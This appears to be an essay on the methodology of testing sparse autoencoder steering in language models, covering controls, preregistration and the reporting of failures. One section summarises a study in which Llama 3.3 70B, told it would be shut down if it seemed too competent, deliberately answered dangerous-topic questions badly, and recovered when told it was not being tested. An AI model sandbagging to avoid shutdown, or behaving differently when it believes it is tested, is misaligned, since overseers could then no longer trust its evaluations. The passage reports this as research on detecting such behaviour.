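A small sample can miss failures. If 10 percent of all latents fail, a random sample of 30 has about a 4 percent chance of containing no failures, because 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04. So after 30 successes in 30 attempts, the true failure rate could still be near 10 percent. As a rule of thumb, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate after *n* attempts without a failure is about 3/*n*.

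| Latents tested | 95% interval if about 38% succeed | Highest plausible failure rate if none fail |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 22% to 54% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 26% to 52% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 29% to 48% | 3.0% |
| 400 | 33% to 43% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 35% to 41% | 0.3% |

Success rates for groups within the sample are less precise than the rate for the whole sample. For often-active latents with high label scores, 17 successes out of 30 give an interval from 39 to 73 percent. For rarely active latents with low scores, 6 out of 30 give an interval from 10 to 37 percent. The first group very probably does better, but the team can't say by how much.

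Generating more completions per latent won't narrow the range much, because the uncertainty comes mainly from which latents were drawn. Treating the sample's 2,000 held-out completions as independent would give a margin of about 2 points, which is far too narrow. The same problem arises with prompts. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a disclaimer in 87.5 percent of 96 unsteered answers, with an interval from 79 to 93 percent. The answers came from only eight questions, and when the researchers resampled whole questions, the interval widened to 77 to 97 percent.

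### What each comparison rules out

The 38 successes could have explanations other than correct labels. A comparison with the unsteered model rules out cases where the concept would have appeared without steering, and four other comparisons address further explanations.

| Comparison | What the team does | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Another active latent | Pushes a different latent that is active on the same text by the same amount | Any latent in use at that point would have this effect |
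| Matched random direction | Pushes a random direction by the same amount | Any disturbance of this size would have this effect |
| Shuffled labels | Scores each latent's output against another latent's label | The judge or the label is so lenient that most outputs pass |
| Plain prompt | Asks the model in words for the predicted effect | These prompts, or this judge, make success impossible |

The same strength setting can change a model's activations by different amounts, since clamping changes them less where a latent is already active. Eftekharizadeh recommends measuring the changes an intervention makes, and found that their sizes differed even after scaling all directions to the same length.

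Steering in a random direction also changes the text. At the strength Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used, it reduced the variety of words by about a third. A useful comparison therefore tests whether a latent's effect differs from that of a random direction. The number of random directions matters too. With five, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen saw no invented codes in 240 outputs, which still allowed a true rate of up to 1.6 percent. With 50 directions and 2,400 outputs, the upper limit fell to 0.5 percent.

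Random directions can also attract convincing labels. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on an older language model, BERT. People read sets of sentences that most activated either one of the model's own coordinates or a random direction, and said whether they saw a pattern. They saw one in 80 percent of the sets for coordinates and 82 percent of the sets for random directions, compared with 14 percent of the sets of random sentences. A demanding version of the comparison would therefore label some random directions from their top texts, in the same way as the latents, and test whether those labels also predict the effects of steering.

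Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whole SAEs on this principle. They trained SAEs in which one part stayed at, or close to, its random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. On a test of editing the model's knowledge through latents, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that training has found the right directions. The result doesn't prove that trained directions are arbitrary, because in one version the directions could still move some way from their starting points, which leaves room for real learning.

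Shuffling the labels tests for a different fault, a judge that passes latents with the wrong labels. Suppose four of the 100 latents pass when the judge scores them against another latent's label. If latents with wrong labels pass at that rate, the base rate *p* satisfies 0.38 = *p* + 0.04(1 − *p*), so *p* is about 35 percent. The team should avoid swapping labels between latents whose labels are nearly identical, such as the three in Llama Scope labelled "references to coffee".

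Eftekharizadeh's own experiment shows why a random direction isn't always an adequate control. He gave models multiple-choice questions with an added cue, a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The cue made the models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but they seldom mentioned the expert when explaining their answers. He wanted to know whether the part of the computation that produces the explanation uses the cue. In the strongest case, he fitted a direction that tracked the cue very closely, and intervening on it had a clearly larger effect than intervening on a matched random direction.

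He then shuffled which cue belonged to which question and fitted a second direction in the same way. This second direction reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect, so most of the apparent result came from the fitting procedure, not the cue. A team that selects latents by comparing harmful with harmless text faces the same risk, and can check for it by shuffling the "harmful" and "harmless" labels and repeating the selection.

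### Active latents in a multiple-choice audit

*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, an October 2026 audit of latents in multiple-choice answering, shows how much a comparison with other active latents can change a result. The researchers looked for latents that predict wrong answers in two small Gemma 3 models. They removed those that mainly tracked formatting, answer letters or topic, which left 55 to test. As controls, they drew other latents at random from those active on the test questions, and they applied the same interventions to both groups.

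They measured the margin, the gap between the model's score for the right answer and its score for the strongest wrong one. When they intervened on the text of the question or the answer options, the selected latents moved the margin by 0.187 on average and the random ones by 0.146. When they intervened on the last token of the prompt, the selected latents moved it by 0.154 and the random ones by 0.237. Steering only the selected latents would have shown a measurable effect in both places.

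Very few answers changed. On the question and option text, the selected latents corrected 0.19 percent of wrong answers, compared with 0.06 percent for the random latents. In more than 41,000 interventions, the selected latents turned 35 wrong answers right and 36 right answers wrong. The 35 corrections came from only 14 combinations of latent, prompt and position, because the researchers ran five versions of each intervention. A paper could print several of those corrections as striking examples of a repaired mistake.

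The controls were not exactly matched for how often latents are active or how far the intervention moved them. After the researchers adjusted for the size of the intervention and other differences, the selected latents clearly moved the margin more than the controls only on the answer options. Matching matters because the latents chosen by an existing method were active on 58 percent of prompts at the median, compared with about 0.13 percent for the other two groups. They moved the margin by 1.76 at the last token, more than seven times as much as the random latents, but did not correct errors detectably more often.

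### A prompt that beat every latent

*Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?* describes a small experiment that included a plain prompt. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. The researchers told Llama 3.3 70B that it would be shut down if it seemed too competent, and gave it 1,000 multiple-choice questions on dangerous topics in biology, chemistry and computer security. Its accuracy fell from 58.6 to 15.6 percent. They then steered the model with 15 hand-picked latents, each at four strengths, and calculated how much of the lost accuracy came back:

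$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{steered accuracy} - 15.6}{58.6 - 15.6} .$$

| Intervention | Group | Best recovery |
|---|---|---|
| "Random selection probability word problems", strength −1 | Unrelated | 26.3% |
| "Intentional misrepresentation of true capability…", strength −1 | Sandbagging | 24.7% |
| Japanese emoticons, strength 0.5 | Unrelated | about 21.8% |
| A sentence telling the model that this is not a test | Prompt | 83.3% |

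If the researchers had tested only the five latents they thought relevant, the latent in the second row would have made an excellent demonstration. Its label describes sandbagging almost exactly, and suppressing the latent recovered a quarter of the lost accuracy. But of the latents they had chosen as unrelated to the task, one for word problems did slightly better and one for emoticons did nearly as well. The researchers describe the results as mixed and suggest that steering may just have added noise.

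The numbers fit that explanation well. The questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25 percent, which would count as a 22 percent recovery. The sandbagging model scored below chance because it was avoiding right answers, and anything that disrupted this would bring it back towards chance. The best latent raised accuracy to about 26.9 percent. With 1,000 questions, that isn't clearly different from guessing, even before accounting for its being the best of 60 combinations of latent and strength. The obvious next test would have been to steer with matched random directions.

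The prompt raised accuracy to about 51 percent, which guessing can't explain. This shows that the model still had most of the knowledge and could express it in this format, so the questions and scoring weren't why the latents failed to recover more. The result doesn't establish whether any label is right. The researchers also don't expect the same prompt to work on a model that is sandbagging competently, so its success here isn't a reason to prefer prompts in that case.

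### Who has proposed preregistration

Most of the proposals come from neighbouring fields. *Preregistering NLP Research* covers language processing in general, and Vaccaro's template is for behavioural experiments on models. Within interpretability, Räuker, Ho and colleagues called for randomly drawn or adversarial tasks, and the 2024 position paper called for severe tests but did not present preregistration as the remedy.

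Several teams ran tests that could fail in 2026. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) fixed its hypotheses, analysis and verdict rule before examining its measurements of SAE directions in Gemma, and the result was the opposite of the prediction. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) required a preliminary stage to succeed before the causal test could begin. The model missed the required standard, so the researchers stopped the preliminary stage.

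*Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) has the most instructive plan, although it studies a neural network that models fluid flow. The researchers looked for two internal directions that work as dials. They trained five fresh networks and set aside two sealed datasets, opening each only once. They decided in advance that the design would pass if both dials worked in at least four of the five networks, partly pass with three, and fail with two or fewer. The plan also required that an untrained network show no working dial in any of its three runs. The result was "partially supported", a verdict they had worded in advance.

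None of these studies tests whether randomly drawn latents steer as labelled. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's screen came closer, but it used the 50 top-ranked latents and addressed a different question.

### Evidence from other sciences

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only two (8 percent) did. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had registered their outcomes in advance.

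Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. Kaplan and Irvin argue that researchers might therefore have reported almost half of the later trials as successes if they hadn't named their main outcomes in advance. A steering team has the same freedom to pick a successful result when it chooses among latents, prompts and strengths after seeing the output.

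The timing fits registration well, but other things also changed around 2000, and a comparison of two periods can't separate their effects from registration's. For example, regulators were approving fewer new heart drugs, so the later trials may have tested weaker treatments. Kaplan and Irvin did rule out tougher comparisons in the later trials as an explanation, since about 60 percent of trials in both periods used a placebo.

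In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared ordinary psychology papers with registered reports, which a journal reviews and accepts before anyone knows the results. The first hypothesis was confirmed in 96 percent of 152 ordinary papers and 44 percent of 71 registered reports. They think the gap is plausibly due in part to less selective publication and fewer false positives among registered reports. Researchers may also choose this format for hypotheses they are less sure of, which would widen the gap.

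The evidence that registration alone helps is weaker. *Preregistration in practice* compared preregistered psychology studies with similar studies that were not preregistered. It did not find a smaller share of positive results among the preregistered ones, although they had larger samples. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely to favour the drug as unregistered ones. One explanation offered in the paper is that companies registered the trials they expected to go well.

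A journal that has accepted a registered report publishes it whatever the result, but a team that has only deposited a plan can still abandon the study or publish only the favorable results. That may explain part of the difference. The plan for a steering test should therefore include a promise to publish the outcome for all 100 latents.

### Objections to preregistering steering tests

Much of the best work on language models began with curiosity and no firm hypothesis. Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, worry that if preregistration becomes a mark of quality, supervisors will discourage students from such work. The usual reply is that exploration needs no preregistered plan as long as researchers describe it as exploration. A team could find the Golden Gate latent without a plan, but would need one to make a claim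 about labels in general.

Some evidence suggests that planning doesn't make research dull. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers reviewed 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports as more rigorous and saw no difference in novelty or creativity. But this doesn't fully address Søgaard and colleagues' concern about studies that people might never start.

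The harder problem is that steering experiments are cheap enough for a team to run the whole test in private, see which settings work and then register those. Some economists have argued that preregistration is therefore pointless for experiments on language models, which can cost a dollar and take 30 seconds. Vaccaro argues instead that cheap experiments increase the need for a record because they make searching easier. To show how much searching can change a result, she simulated a standard test of whether a model's estimates drift towards a number it has just seen. Across 2,430 reasonable versions of the test, the results ranged from a strong effect to a strong effect in the opposite direction.

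Her remedy of making researchers disclose their pilot work depends on their honesty. A steering team can do better because it samples from a large dictionary. It can first deposit the population, the procedure and the pass mark, and name a public random number that doesn't exist yet, such as next week's lottery result, as the seed for the draw. Once the number is published, the team draws the latents, writes and deposits its predictions, and starts the run. Private rehearsals could still help the team choose a favourable pass mark, but not a favourable set of latents. To know in advance how every possible draw would turn out, it would have to steer all 16,000 latents, which would take 1.6 million completions, and it could then publish the base rate instead.

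A fixed plan can also be bad. The rule in Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's screen, for example, missed their own known case. Because the rule was on record, readers can see what went wrong, and a later team can avoid the same mistake by testing its rule on known cases first.

Finally, labels are often so vague that a prediction may depend more on who writes it than on the latent. To measure this, two people can separately write predictions from the same labels for all 100 latents, and the judge can score the same outputs against both sets. The number of latents that pass with one set and fail with the other shows how much the results depend on interpretation. The shuffled comparison will expose labels that are too broad, because they will tend to pass with other latents' outputs as well. If many labels turn out to be too vague to test, steering demonstrations can't have confirmed them either.

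## How to report failures, and how to read a paper that leaves them out

A team that hasn't preregistered its experiment can still report what it tried. The record takes about a dozen lines, and most of the entries are already in the experiment's scripts and logs. The form below describes an imaginary study with invented numbers.

| Line | Entry (all numbers invented) |
|---|---|
| Latents searched | 32,768 labels from one layer, by keyword, for 12 concepts |
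| Latents tried | 60, steered at eight strengths on five tuning prompts |
| Latents kept for the final test | 24, which worked on at least three tuning prompts |
| Latents shown in the paper | 4, picked by hand from the successes |
| Prompts and samples | 20 new prompts per latent, one completion each |
| Strength | The best of the eight on the tuning prompts, then fixed |
| Pass mark | At least 10 of 20 completions coherent and as the label predicts |
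| Steered as labelled | 15 |
| Wrong effect | 2 |
| No visible effect | 3 |
| Broken text | 4 |
| Judge | A language model that saw the label but not which outputs were steered |

The fair headline is that 15 of the 60 latents tried, or 25 percent, steered as labelled. This is a lower limit, since some of the 36 latents that the team dropped after tuning might have passed the final test. It also describes only latents that someone picked for their labels, so it isn't a base rate for the dictionary. The headline changes if the team leaves something out:

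| What the team leaves out | Headline |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| The four cases of broken text | 15 of 56 (27%) |
| The final test on new prompts | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| The 36 latents dropped after tuning | 15 of 24 (63%) |
| Everything except the printed examples | 4 of 4 (100%) |

All the numbers in these headlines are correct. The most important single line in this example is the number of latents tried, and a team can't recover that number later if it keeps no log of its early attempts.

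### Disclosure practices already in use

In their reply to AxBench, Jørgensen and Hansen print seven randomly chosen steered outputs, three of which have an overall score of zero. When steered with a "China" latent and asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, the model recommended Beijing. With an "equipment" latent, its tips for greener holidays became advice about shoes. A team choosing examples by hand would probably have left both out.

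The pair say they chose strengths that gave a visible effect, whether or not it matched the label. That keeps the examples from favouring the label, but the seven examples can't show how often a latent has no visible effect, so the four non-zero scores are not a success rate. Readers can look for the missing cases in the generated text that the pair released, but they have to count the failures themselves.

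Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen released their outputs with a script that recalculates every number in the paper and stops if one doesn't match. The script catches copying errors and numbers left over from an older version of the data. Readers who doubt the paper's coherence measures can also rescore the saved outputs with a different measure. However, a script like this can't detect runs that the researchers never saved.

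### Papers that state how often they failed

Some interpretability papers report how often their method fails. The best-known example is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), in which Anthropic researchers used circuit tracing to map how Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal units affect one another on a single prompt. They tested the maps by suppressing or activating groups of units. They write that the method gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", and that all the cases they present are successes.

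The one-in-four figure is rough. The researchers call it difficult to quantify, judged for themselves what counted as "satisfying", and don't say how many prompts they tried. If they meant 5 prompts out of 20, the 95 percent interval would run from 11 to 47 percent, and if they meant 50 out of 200, from 20 to 31 percent. The figure is also a share of prompts, not latents, so it doesn't measure how many labels are right. It is still very useful, because someone who read only the case studies would have no reason to expect unsatisfying results on three prompts in four.

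They also report a rate for their finding that the model plans rhymes ahead. They found units for the planned word in about half of the poems they examined. For the other half, they suggest that their tools may have missed the units or that the model may not always plan.

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) reports how often steering hit its target in four subject areas, before and after a search for a better steering strength for the cases that missed.

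| Subject area | Hits before the search | Hits after |
|---|---|---|
| USA | 31.4% | 43.1% |
| Books | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| Paintings | 4.4% | 11.1% |
| Products | 23.5% | 25.8% |

If the paper had printed only the last column, readers could not have known that retrying misses produced more than a quarter of the hits in the largest area and more than half of the hits for paintings.

A paper can also report where its failures occur. *WriteSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to models that carry a running memory from token to token, compared replacing a component with an SAE unit to deleting the component. Deletion did better in 370 of 4,851 cases, or 7.6 percent. The share was 12.3 percent in the quarter of cases with the smallest effects and 4.9 percent in the quarter with the largest, which suggests that deletion won many of these cases by a small margin.

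*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a weak result alongside a strong one. On one dataset, steering a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a selected latent raised refusals from 3.2 to 51.6 percent, while a random latent left them at 3.1 percent. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, refusals reached only 9.6 percent with the selected latent. The paper also notes that it tested steering only on refusal.

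### Why failures go unreported

Researchers can leave out failures without acting in bad faith. A conference paper has room for only a few outputs, and a latent that changed nothing makes a dull figure. But limited space explains missing examples better than a missing failure count, since one sentence is enough to report that 45 of 60 latents failed.

Researchers need a threshold for success to count failures, and they haven't agreed on one. Khan and colleagues required a 10-point rise in refusals, while AxBench averages a score from 0 to 2. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small transformers, sets numerical thresholds before the analysis so that claims that miss them can't be "silently re-scoped to a weaker form". The paper credits three of its most useful results to failures that the thresholds exposed, including a negative answer to one of its conjectures.

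A steering failure is also easy to explain away. A latent that did nothing at one strength might work at a higher one, and a label that missed might only need rewording, so the researcher may regard the experiment as unfinished rather than failed. *Probe Prompting* tested the first possibility by raising the strength on 80 near misses from the default of 20 to 50, 100 and 200. This produced no new hits, and the existing hits deteriorated. After a check like this, a team can report that the steering failed.

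When a model is closed, nobody outside the company can count the failures that a paper leaves out. Users of Golden Gate Claude could talk to a model with one latent turned up, but they couldn't turn up a different one.

Habit probably plays a part too. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten interpretability papers, including *Scaling Monosemanticity*, and judged that none contained a test that could have shown its causal claim to be false. Three partly checked how sensitive their results were. The verdict is arguably harsh on *Scaling Monosemanticity*, where clamping a latent could have produced text unrelated to its label. One person coded the papers, and the pair chose them to illustrate their argument, so the count isn't an estimate for the field. In a follow-up on 30 papers, two coders working from titles and abstracts agreed about falsifiability 77 percent of the time, which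 shows that the judgement is partly subjective.

Lin and Liu want authors to list the assumptions behind a causal claim, test at least one, and say how the conclusion would change if that assumption failed. For SAEs, one assumption is that the dictionary recovers the model's own units. They cite experiments by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the latents in a larger SAE were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data. A reporting form wouldn't reveal this problem, because a latent can steer as labelled every time without being a basic unit of the model.

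### When an example needs no rate

Lindsey and colleagues make a good defence of their selected cases as "existence proofs". They found units for "rabbit" and "habit" active before the second line of a couplet had begun, although they had expected the model to improvise its rhymes. When they suppressed the planned "rabbit", the model rewrote the line to end with "habit". That would be worth publishing even if it happened in one poem out of ten. Nobody at that stage of the research had a list of mechanisms to sample from, so a rate would have had no clear meaning, and requiring one for every example would have delayed the discovery.

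One example can show that a mechanism exists, provided it holds up on a repeat run and against controls, and the researchers claim nothing broader. If they call their examples typical, or describe what "features" do without saying which ones, they are making a claim about frequency and need to give a count to support it.

### Auditing without a denominator

Readers can seldom tell from the examples whether they were cherry-picked. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, studied this problem for a different kind of explanation, such as "you would have got the loan if you had earned more". Many such explanations can be true of one decision, so a lender could give the one about income and withhold the one about gender. The researchers found that an auditor could rarely detect this, even with full access to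 the procedure, because honest explanations differ from one another more than cherry-picking changes them. They recommend fixing the procedure in advance over trying to catch manipulation afterwards.

A reader can list the choices that a steering paper leaves unreported and check which claims would hold whatever the team plausibly chose, without guessing at the team's honesty. The claims to check are that some latents steer as labelled, that the label on this latent is right, and that most labels are right. For the last claim, the reader can also work out which base rates are compatible with the successes if the team tried two, 20 or 1,000 latents.

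*Qwen-Scope* (2026) is a good paper to practise on. In it, the Qwen team released SAEs for every layer of seven language models. The paper illustrates steering with what it calls "two representative case studies". In one, a Qwen3 model had answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked latents by their activation on that answer, found a highly active one for Chinese, suppressed it, and got an answer entirely in English. In the other, the team activated a latent for classical Chinese while the model continued a story in modern Chinese, and the continuation took on a classical style.

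The description and the caption leave these choices open:

| Choice | Removing the Chinese | Adding a classical style |
|---|---|---|
| Latent | Number 6159, "highly activated" on the faulty answer | Number 36398, with no account of the search |
| Prompt | One that had already gone wrong | One story in modern Chinese |
| Model size and layer | Not stated | Not stated |
| Strength | Not stated | Not stated |
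| Completions per setting | Not stated | Not stated |
| Other latents tried | Not stated | Not stated |

Leaving out the layer matters because every layer has its own dictionary and numbering. According to the release's list, 120 of the Qwen3 dictionaries are large enough to contain a latent numbered 36398. Anyone repeating the experiment would first have to find out which of them the team used.

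The language-mixing example is weak evidence, because the team started from an answer that had gone wrong. How strongly one clean steered answer supports a real effect depends on how often unsteered answers mix languages, which the paper doesn't report. If 5 percent do, a clean answer favours a real effect by at most 1.05 to 1, and asking again without steering would usually have fixed the problem. If 90 percent do, the ratio could be as high as 10 to 1. The team may have removed the randomness by always taking the most likely token. In that case the intervention did cause the change, but a small push in almost any direction might have done the same. Only a comparison with other directions would show whether this latent was, as the paper puts it, the "responsible internal feature".

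The classical-style example is much better evidence. A model continuing a modern story is unlikely to switch to classical Chinese without steering, so the change is good evidence that the latent did something close to what its label describes. The example supports the claim that some latents steer as labelled, but it supports this particular label less firmly, because "old-fashioned literary prose" or "historical fiction" might predict much the same continuation. Testing the latent on a recipe or a news report would help distinguish between these labels.

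Neither example supports a claim about most labels. To see how little they say, grant that both are successes and suppose that the team tried *n* latents drawn at random. The lowest base rate *p* that is reasonably compatible with at least two successes solves

$$1 - (1-p)^n - n\,p\,(1-p)^{n-1} = 0.05 .$$

| Latents tried | Lowest plausible base rate | Share of successes if no others worked |
|---|---|---|
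| 2 | 22% | 100% |
| 10 | 3.7% | 20% |
| 20 | 1.8% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.36% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.04% | 0.2% |

The highest plausible base rate is 100 percent in every row, since all the unreported latents might have worked as well. Even the first row is generous, because the team didn't draw its latents at random. It picked one for its activity on a Chinese passage and presumably the other for its connection with classical Chinese. If the language-mixing case doesn't count, one success in one attempt gives a lower limit of only 5 percent. The team therefore gives no evidence for calling these two cases "representative", although they may well be typical.

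Because the SAEs are public, someone could easily settle much of this once the team stated the layer and strength. They would need to run the language-mixing prompt repeatedly without steering, with latent 6159 suppressed, and with another active latent suppressed by the same amount. If the fault appears in 5 percent of unsteered answers and suppressing latent 6159 removes it, 100 runs of each would give about five faulty answers without steering and none with 6159 suppressed, a difference that chance could still explain. With 200 runs of each, a difference of ten to none would be convincing.

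### An effect too large for luck

Reporting more numbers doesn't always settle whether a latent's label is accurate. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) steered Llama 3.3 70B with latents labelled for deception and roleplay. They first told the model to focus on its own focusing, then asked whether it was conscious. In each trial they steered two to four latents drawn at random from their set. The answer was yes in 96 percent of 50 trials with the latents suppressed, and in 16 percent of 50 trials with them amplified.

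The method section describes the set of latents but omits how many the team considered for it. This omission hardly weakens the evidence that an effect exists. Even if the team had tried a million sets and kept the best, random variation would produce a gap this large less than once in a billion times. The paper gives the same test statistic, *z* = 8.06, for its curves of six individual latents, but a calculation shows that the figure comes from the combined trials, so the curves have no separate test.

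Selection could still matter for the labels. A large dictionary probably contains many latents that shift a yes-or-no answer for various reasons, and a search by effect could find some whose labels happen to fit a story. The label "deception" also doesn't predict which way the answer should move. Berg and colleagues argue that if claims of consciousness were roleplay, amplifying these latents should have produced more such claims, and they take the opposite result as a sign that the model's denials may be the roleplay. If the claims had increased, the same labels would have supported the opposite conclusion.

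Their second experiment is a better test of the labels, because amplifying latents that represent deception should make answers to factual questions less truthful. On 817 questions built around common misconceptions, the model gave truthful answers 44 percent of the time with the latents suppressed and 20 percent with them amplified. That result fits the labels, but it would also fit if amplifying the latents damaged the model's answers in general. An auditor would next compare these scores with those from the unsteered model and from equally strong steering of unrelated latents.
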